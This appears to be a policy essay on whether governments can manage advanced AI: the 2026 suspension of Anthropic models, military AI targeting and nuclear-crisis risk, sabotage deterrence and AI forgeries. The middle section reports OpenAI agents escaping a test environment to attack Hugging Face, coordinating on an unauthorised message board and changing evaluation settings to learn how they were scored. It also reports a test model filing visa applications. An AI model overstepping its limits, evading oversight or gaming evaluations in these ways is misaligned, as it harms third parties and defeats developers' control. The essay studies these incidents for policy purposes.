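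Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The government's motives are also hard to judge. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

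### The defenders who lost access

European governments, companies and research institutes that used Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing lost access without notice, as did NATO, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic had been discussing access for the EU's cybersecurity agency only days earlier. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

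These defenders wanted the model to find flaws in their systems before attackers did. During the suspension, attackers could still use other models. That makes the order look worse if Anthropic was right that the weakness added little. If the weakness had been severe, shutting out defenders for a few days might have been justified, though the government could have reduced the harm to them by letting trusted organisations keep Mythos 5 from the start.

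Christakis disagrees with the many European politicians who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans lost both models too and the government's first request would have covered every user. But he thinks Europe did depend on the models. He also rejects the suggestion that Europe would be better off without such models, since European banks and hospitals would then be slower to find their own weaknesses.

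Brussels negotiated with the White House to get access back. The European Commission can now restrict a model's sale in the EU, but its legal powers would not have helped because it cannot make a foreign government keep a model available.

### An export law used as a recall power

Christakis argues that officials chose export controls because they had no better law for the purpose. The United States has no power to recall AI software of the kind its drug regulator has over medicines. The main alternatives had serious problems:

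- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it has an exception for information that might protect a service that generates text.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government direct companies to produce things and put defence orders first. It fits poorly with an order to stop offering a product.

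Export controls were quick to use, but they restrict access by nationality instead of by the risk a person poses. The order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. The US government made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

The order therefore stopped American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to improve their nationality checks in case the government imposes such controls again. If AI developers follow this advice, the next such order might leave a dangerous model running across the United States, unlike the order in June.

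### How the government performed

On the five capacities of readiness, the American government did best at acting quickly.

| Capacity | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Partial | Officials learned of the weakness early, but from another company's researchers and not through a routine reporting system |
| Understanding | Weak | They did not establish how much the weakness added to what other models could do |
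| Legal authority | Weak | The law they used covered only foreign nationals |
| Acting in time | Strong | Both models were off within hours of the order |
| Recovering | Partial | Service returned in under three weeks, but allied defenders had no access in the meantime |

The weak rating for understanding is the most troubling because the government had relevant expertise, but the officials who signed the order may not have drawn on it first. American officials had worked with Anthropic to test the safeguards before launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Its researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) played no part in the decision, though it had reportedly received the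 finding earlier.

A quick suspension on thin evidence can still be right. Suppose p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H is the extra harm each day if officials leave a dangerous model running, and C is the daily cost of suspending a safe one. Suspension makes sense if:

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 99 times C, officials should act whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But H includes only the harm that this model adds. If criminals can get the same help from other models, H is close to zero and a suspension achieves almost nothing, however alarming the behaviour looks. This is why Anthropic's comparison was so important. Officials could defend switching the model off for a day or two while someone made that comparison, but 18 days is much harder to defend.

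### Testing before release

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the suspension. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a routine process, so nothing was yet due when officials had to deal with Fable 5. The process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered".
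2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. The shorter period is less of a burden on developers, but leaves little time to design new tests if a model has unexpected abilities.

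Companies have mostly been willing to cooperate. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate after the June suspension, in which it lost its best product for 18 days. It promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for government tests. DW cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the end of the controls partly to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks.

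Early access gives officials a chance to understand a model before millions of people depend on it, and to learn whom to call when something goes wrong. It cannot replace the power to withdraw a model later. Testers inside and outside government spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a weakness that worried senior officials within days of the launch.

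The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation. It has no power to block a release, so its influence depends on developers and ministers taking its findings seriously. The European Commission has the clearest legal powers of the three, but it has had them only since 2 August and has not yet shown that it can use them quickly.

### Staff and money

In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its institute. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. These founding budgets don't determine what the two institutes can do now, but they help explain why the British one became a leading public source of test results on dangerous capabilities.

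A classified test needs people who can run it, interpret surprising results and repeat the work for each new model. AI companies compete for the same people, and recruitment in Washington has been slow. The US Tech Force, a federal programme launched in December 2025 to bring technical staff into government, had hired only ten people by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The June executive order told officials to expand the programme's cybersecurity hiring.

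Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would help fill this gap but would make government testers somewhat less independent. Testers who depend on a company's engineers may find it awkward to conclude that the company's model is unsafe. They could reduce this problem by pooling contributions from several developers and keeping enough of their own computing power to repeat the most important tests.

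### The break-in at Hugging Face

Government testing before release would not have prevented the most serious AI incident of the summer, because the developer was still testing the models internally. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when they left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems, where they stayed active for four and a half days. OpenAI should have been watching for such an attack, but Hugging Face's own security alarms detected it. OpenAI then said that the intrusion had come from an evaluation.

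No public body had a team ready to investigate what had happened inside OpenAI. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did much of that work instead. They spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. Defense One (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones.

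The investigation changed both the known scale of the incident and the explanation for it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first said its agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded that most seemed to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the answers would not remove the motive METR described.

METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That is better than METR's later study of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted. But OpenAI had let the investigators in voluntarily, and they examined events only up to 13 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a further incident on 19 July, in which five agents gained access to the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings.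 A public investigator with legal powers could have extended the inquiry without OpenAI's permission.

METR wants companies to log all such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation. Aviation has had a similar system for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, and American law bars the board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to be frank about what went wrong.

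### The legal aftermath

Governments have instead relied mainly on investigations and lawsuits meant to establish who broke the law. By early October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. Stan wrote in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that formal demands would probably follow within weeks. METR may hold useful evidence, but fewer independent investigators will volunteer if they expect to be investigated themselves.

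California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The case could force OpenAI to disclose internal documents and show whether existing law makes developers responsible for what their agents do during tests. Because it will probably take years, it does little to contain the next incident, though it can deter future carelessness.

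By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. But some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale in Europe but not against a more capable one that breaks into European computers during development.

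### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. His membership should help if an AI failure threatens banks.

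The White House's AI task force can coordinate agencies, consult companies and the public, and ask for reports, but it has no budget or legal authority of its own. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

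Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, failed safeguards and similar problems. This is the most useful part of the plan, because officials learned of the summer's incidents too haphazardly. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, and that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so companies have no new legal duty to report.

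The warning has some force because the leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can demand documents. But Ferguson is already investigating two of the companies that the task force needs to share information with. Their lawyers may advise them to say as little as possible unless the government separates safety reports from enforcement.

Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will also run a working group on the voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the results. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to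 join.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the companies set up a body to write their own standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. That authority has public-interest directors and thousands of members, so a few firms cannot easily control it. A six-member body would be much easier to capture. Nguyen would add hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and let allies' institutes take part.

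### A better-run intervention

Suppose researchers at a bank discover that a newly released model can help criminals break into payment systems, despite its safeguards. A government that had learned from June would handle the report roughly as follows:

1. The researchers call a single government contact that answers day and night. The contact alerts the developer and the officials who tested the model before release.
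2. Within a day, those officials repeat the finding and try the same thing on other models. They judge how much help the model adds, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much skill an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover the technique. Anthropic and its partners have proposed a scale based on these four criteria, but the government should decide how severe a finding must be before it acts.
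3. The developer first blocks the dangerous task if it can. Officials suspend the whole model only if that fails or if waiting even a day would be too dangerous.
4. If they order a suspension, they give the developer written reasons and show it as much of the evidence as security allows. They notify allies at the same time, and hospitals, banks and other approved defenders keep their access, whatever their nationality.
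5. The suspension lapses after a week unless a separate body renews it. Afterwards, officials publish an account of what they found and whether the suspension helped.

The fourth step needs preparation, because nobody can vet thousands of foreign defenders in an evening. Governments could agree on a list of approved defenders in advance and rehearse moving them to a restricted version of the model. The suspension needs a new law that covers both domestic and foreign users. Anthropic said on the night of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, so at least one leading developer might accept such a law.

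Even a well-drafted law would work only for models that run on computers the developer or its cloud partners control. Once people have downloaded a model, governments cannot retrieve every copy. Open models may soon catch up with a suspended one, so officials should use the time before then to get the exposed software fixed.

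## Whether states can manage military AI and the crises it may cause

In June 2026 the US government could order an AI company to switch off its models. But when armed forces use AI, the state has to restrain its own officers, and no outside supervisor can make them stop. States face the separate problems of keeping human judgment in decisions to use force and keeping the peace if AI quickly makes one country much stronger than another.

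### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

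There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the military compound nearby. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the White House rejected the report. Planners may still have targeted the building because they thought it was something other than a school.

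Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, has published the most detailed account of how that happened. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it, military records still listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended it for attack. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission that Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

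The right information was available. An American analyst had noticed the change years earlier but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, according to *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), a Russian state media summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

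People still dispute how much AI was to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which it had not done by late November.

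Outdated records can cause a mistake like the one in Minab even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified the building and their databases did not show the embassy's new location. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and those hours had given people a chance to notice errors.

Supporters of AI targeting systems expect them to make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examed early American use of these systems in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after their introduction, and the paper found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, since the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. It is a better reason to doubt that AI makes strikes more accurate, a claim armed forces should be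 able to support with their own records.

### Reviewing 1,000 targets a day

The laws of war already require attackers to "verify the status" of a target to make sure they are not harming civilians, according to Janina Dill, an expert on those laws at Oxford University (The New York Times, 2026). A person who clicks "approve" without verifying the target has made the final decision only in a formal sense.

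Suppose 20 officers, each working ten hours a day, must review a daily list of 1,000 proposed targets, and two of them must check each target. They have six minutes for each check. Allowing half an hour per check would take 100 officers. If 1% of the proposed targets are mistakes, each day's list contains ten. Reviewers who catch nine of the ten will let one through every day. If they trust the software and catch only half, they will let five through.

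The database that Maven used contained the Minab error, so more time would not have helped reviewers if they had checked only that database. They needed a separate source, such as recent satellite images, a map of schools or the analyst's note. They also needed the authority to take a target off the list without having to prove it was civilian.

The pace of the war is a poor excuse for failing to check sites attacked on the first day. The building had been a school for years, so planners could have checked it long before the war began. Speed is a much bigger problem for targets that forces discover during the fighting, such as a missile launcher that may move within minutes. A commander could reasonably allow a shorter check for a launcher in open desert than for a building in a town. If there are too few reviewers to check the buildings properly, commanders can keep the review meaningful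 only by striking fewer of them.

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. AI verification could help because software can compare thousands of old records with new images faster than people can, but its value depends on whether the checking system has information that the targeting system lacks. Commanders could measure how well the checks work by secretly adding known mistakes to practice target lists and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons.

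### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. ThePrint reported in March that the talks concern weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. A system like Maven, which recommends targets to people, does not fit that description, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the strike on Minab.

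On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, listed them in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility.

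Governments interpret the requirement for human judgment very differently. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted on major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

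On 21 November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called the mandate watered down, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

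The decision moves the talks from discussion to drafting a text, but it leaves open whether the result will bind anyone. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a rule. Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without Russia or the United States, as countries did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not directly restrain the countries that stayed out, but it might make autonomous weapons less acceptable and would give those that joined a common definition of human control.

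### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some nuclear powers have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of every action critical to decisions about using them. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

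These promises are easy to make because no leader wants to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. Outsiders cannot verify them, since no country will let a rival inspect its command system. The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower than the 2022 statement because it covers only the decision. A president could make that decision personally and still depend on AI to warn of an attack, estimate its size and list possible responses.

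In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Ground radar later detected nothing. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not depend on the warning system, and he had a few minutes to think. A promise of human control means little if an AI system supplies all the information or if commanders plan to respond faster than anyone can question it.

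### Why a weakening state might fight now

The second problem could arise even if every officer used AI carefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

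Suppose states A and B can divide an income of 1 in every period, such as the income from disputed territory. If they fight, the winner gets all of it forever, and each side loses 0.1 per period because of the war. B has a 50% chance of winning now, but A is about to develop much better military AI, which will reduce B's chance to 20%. Both states value the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10.

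If B fights now, it can expect:

(0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.0

To prevent this, A could offer B everything in the first period, which is worth 1. From the second period on, A could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from a war, so it will never accept less than that in peace. That leaves at most 0.3 per period for B, and the best peace that B can believe in is worth:

1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10) = 3.7

B therefore attacks, although both states would prefer a lasting peace. A expects only 4.0 from the war, compared with 6.3 from this peace, so it would gladly give B the missing 0.3. But A has already offered everything it has in the first period, and B knows that A will have no reason to give more once it is stronger. This calculation assumes that A will be as generous as it can credibly be. If A used its full strength in later bargaining, B would get only 0.1 per period after the first, and peace would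 be worth only 1.9 to B.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Situation | War now, value to B | Best credible peace, value to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original example | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| Inspectors limit A's AI, so B's later chance is 25% | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| AI adds 0.1 per period from the second period, but only in peace | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| AI adds the same amount, and the winner of a war keeps it | 4.45 | 3.88 |
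| War costs each side 0.12 per period | 3.80 | 3.88 |

Verification helps by making the shift in power smaller. B will prefer peace if its later chance of winning stays above about 23%, so inspectors do not have to keep the two states equal. But they must be able to detect a violation while B can still respond.

Sharing the gains from AI helps prevent war only if those gains depend on peace. A state whose AI needs chips, energy or customers that a war would destroy has a reason to keep sharing. But if the winner of a war can keep the technology and everything it produces, larger gains make fighting more attractive. Promises to share the wealth from AI are therefore much less reassuring than arrangements that would hurt the stronger side if it broke them.

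Real governments will not know these numbers. They may not even know which of them is ahead, and B might wait if it thinks A's project could fail. A nuclear war would also cost far more than 0.12, so the example gives little reason to expect a deliberate nuclear attack over an AI lead. The danger would be greater if B feared A's AI could disable its nuclear forces, or if B had a less harmful option than war.

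### Five hard problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the American research institute RAND, places this danger among several others. The five problems are:

- wonder weapons, meaning a sudden and decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate
- a broader shift in power, as AI changes countries' economies, armies and influence
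- non-experts who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction
- artificial entities with agency, meaning AI systems that act in the world in ways people may not control
- instability, as countries race to develop AI or fear what a rival will do with it

Mitre and Predd warn that solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon first may frighten a rival into attacking. Publishing a powerful model may spread its economic benefits but also help terrorists. A government that gives each problem to a separate agency could easily miss these trade-offs.

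Some problems on the list have stronger evidence than others. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by August 2026, so AI systems have already acted outside their developers' control. Success against a simulated company network makes a powerful cyber weapon more plausible, but it falls far short of showing that a country could disable another's submarines, missiles and command posts together. Leaders could still cause the fifth problem by acting on a mistaken belief that a rival is close to having that ability.

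### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage requires fewer resources, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence based on the threat of it. They describe an escalation ladder in which a state could first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with training runs, then openly attack the power or cooling of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. They want states to make this ladder clear to one another, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

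The numerical example shows why the threat could be credible. If sabotage kept B's chance of winning at 50%, B could get at least 0.4 per period in later bargaining instead of at most 0.3. That difference is worth 0.9 to B today. Even an attempt with a 50% chance of success would be worth making if B gave up less than 0.45 to make it and A did not retaliate.

One of the main objections to sabotaging a rival's AI project is that the rival might well retaliate. The RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a state after it attacks, while the AI version asks a state to strike first, over research that its rival may consider harmless. Developers could also spread their computing across many sites or put it underground, so nobody can be sure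 that sabotage would work.

Jason Ross Arnold also objects, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that satellites can find a large data centre but not a better training method. Progress since then has strengthened this objection, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a visibly larger building. States that cannot see such gains are more likely to attack by mistake or miss a rival's bid.

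Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without certainty, because a government considering a bid for dominance has to worry about sabotage even if the sabotage might fail. That is a fair answer to the claim that deterrence must be perfect, but a mistaken attack is still a danger. The proposal is most useful as a reason to accept inspections. A government that expects a rival to sabotage its secret project may prefer to let inspectors see that the project is limited. Governments would still have to agree on what the inspectors may look at, and the deadlock over international AI governance makes that hard.

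### Practising for a crisis

Few officials have experienced a crisis caused by AI, so researchers have tried to simulate one. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players take the roles of senior American officials. In one scenario, they face damaging cyberattacks and signs that an AI system may be acting without human direction. The right response depends heavily on who is responsible. Threatening another government makes sense if it ordered the attacks. If nobody ordered them, threats achieve nothing, and the players might need that government's help to shut the system down.

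*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. The facilitators often saw races between the teams cause instability. Teams reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment. The game's designers also chose how AI would progress and how dangerous it would be, so the sessions cannot show how likely a race is, though they can show how people reason about one.

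Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

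At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or made a real concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about the chance of a real nuclear war. It comes from only 21 games among three models, which may have treated the exercise as fiction, and the design made nuclear weapons an obvious choice. No government has said that it would let a chatbot decide whether to use them. The effect of deadlines is more worrying, because a military might test a model under calm conditions and then rely on it in a crisis with an ultimatum.

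For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and had language models play the same scenario. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in important individual choices. When the researchers told a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, its decisions barely changed. A ministry that used such models to imitate foreign leaders could therefore miss the differences between a cautious leader and a reckless one.

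These studies test people or models alone, while armed forces are more likely to have tired officers consult a model during a crisis. A defence ministry could give some teams of officers an AI adviser and others none, then run them all through the same simulated crisis with different deadlines. The exercise should include cases in which the adviser gives wrong advice in confident terms because of an outdated record, and the ministry should count how many teams check the advice before they fire.

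## Whether institutions can still tell genuine people and records from AI-made ones

The record that misled planners about the school in Minab was outdated but had once been true. Courts, banks, election offices, newsrooms and survey researchers also have to worry about fabricated records. They have never closely examined most of what they receive. They relied on few people attempting forgery, because a convincing fake took skill, time and money.

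### When forgery becomes cheap

Banks that open accounts online compare a customer's face on video with the photo on an identity card. Courts let a witness vouch for a recording, and reporters trust a familiar voice on the phone. Election offices rely on voters and poll workers to recognise real instructions. Pollsters assume anyone who gives sensible answers is a person.

Suppose a bank's check catches 99 of every 100 forged applications, and each one that gets through earns the forger $50,000. An attempt then brings in $500 on average, so a forger who spends $2,000 on a good forgery loses $1,500 on average. If AI cuts the cost of the forgery to $5, the forger makes an average profit of $495 per attempt, even though the check is as accurate as before.

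In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had doubted the fraudsters' first email until the call. A phone call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

The best current data on losses come from the FBI, which first counted AI-linked complaints separately in its 2025 figures. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI. Victims in these cases reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

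Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves $261 million for all other AI-linked fraud. The FBI puts losses from government impersonation at $798 million and from business email compromise, in which a fraudster often poses as a boss or supplier, at $3 billion. Even if the entire $261 million came from those two crimes, it would be less than 7% of their combined losses.

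The FBI says its figures for AI-related fraud may be too low, and victims often cannot know that a voice was cloned. But the FBI counts any complaint that mentions AI, so the figures may also include scams that sold a nonexistent AI trading program. On present evidence, AI is a growing part of fraud, but most fraud still uses older methods.

### AI survey respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as a survey participant. The agent played a character with a particular age, education and background, remembered its earlier answers, and wrote in a style that matched the character's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also got past "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are easy for AI but hard for people, by pretending it could not answer them.

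Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Each response cost about five cents. In a poll of 1,000 people who split 505 to 495, for instance, adding 11 fake responses for the trailing candidate would reverse the lead for less than a dollar.

The study shows that such fraud is possible but does not measure how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates separate risks, though they agree that survey contamination is real and substantial. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One member of the group works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found chatbots were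 not yet infiltrating such data. Two of the study's researchers also work for Prolific.

People were already corrupting online surveys for money. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the psychologist Leib Litman, whose company recruits survey participants, found a global industry of people who fill out surveys under false pretences. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who had poor English. Companies like Litman's have an interest in reassuring customers, but their findings are compatible with Westwood's, since a cheap method can exist for some time before many people use it.

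Statistical offices are better protected against AI respondents than pollsters who use open online panels. Many official surveys start from a random sample of addresses, so an outsider cannot sign up a thousand AI respondents. Address sampling costs more, and it does not stop a selected household from using a chatbot to answer.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that a genuine recording is fake, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the council advises judges to watch for both fakes and false claims of fakery, and to rely on the rest of the evidence rather than speculation.

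The Iowa Supreme Court took a similar approach on 9 October 2026 in a sexual abuse case summarised in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026). Police never found the device that made the video or traced the file's history. But the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that this video was one, and the court upheld the conviction.

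Politicians may find it harder to dismiss a scandal as false when it is on video than when it is reported in writing. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a politician's scandal and then of the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video. These experiments predate today's video generators, so people may now be more willing to doubt video.

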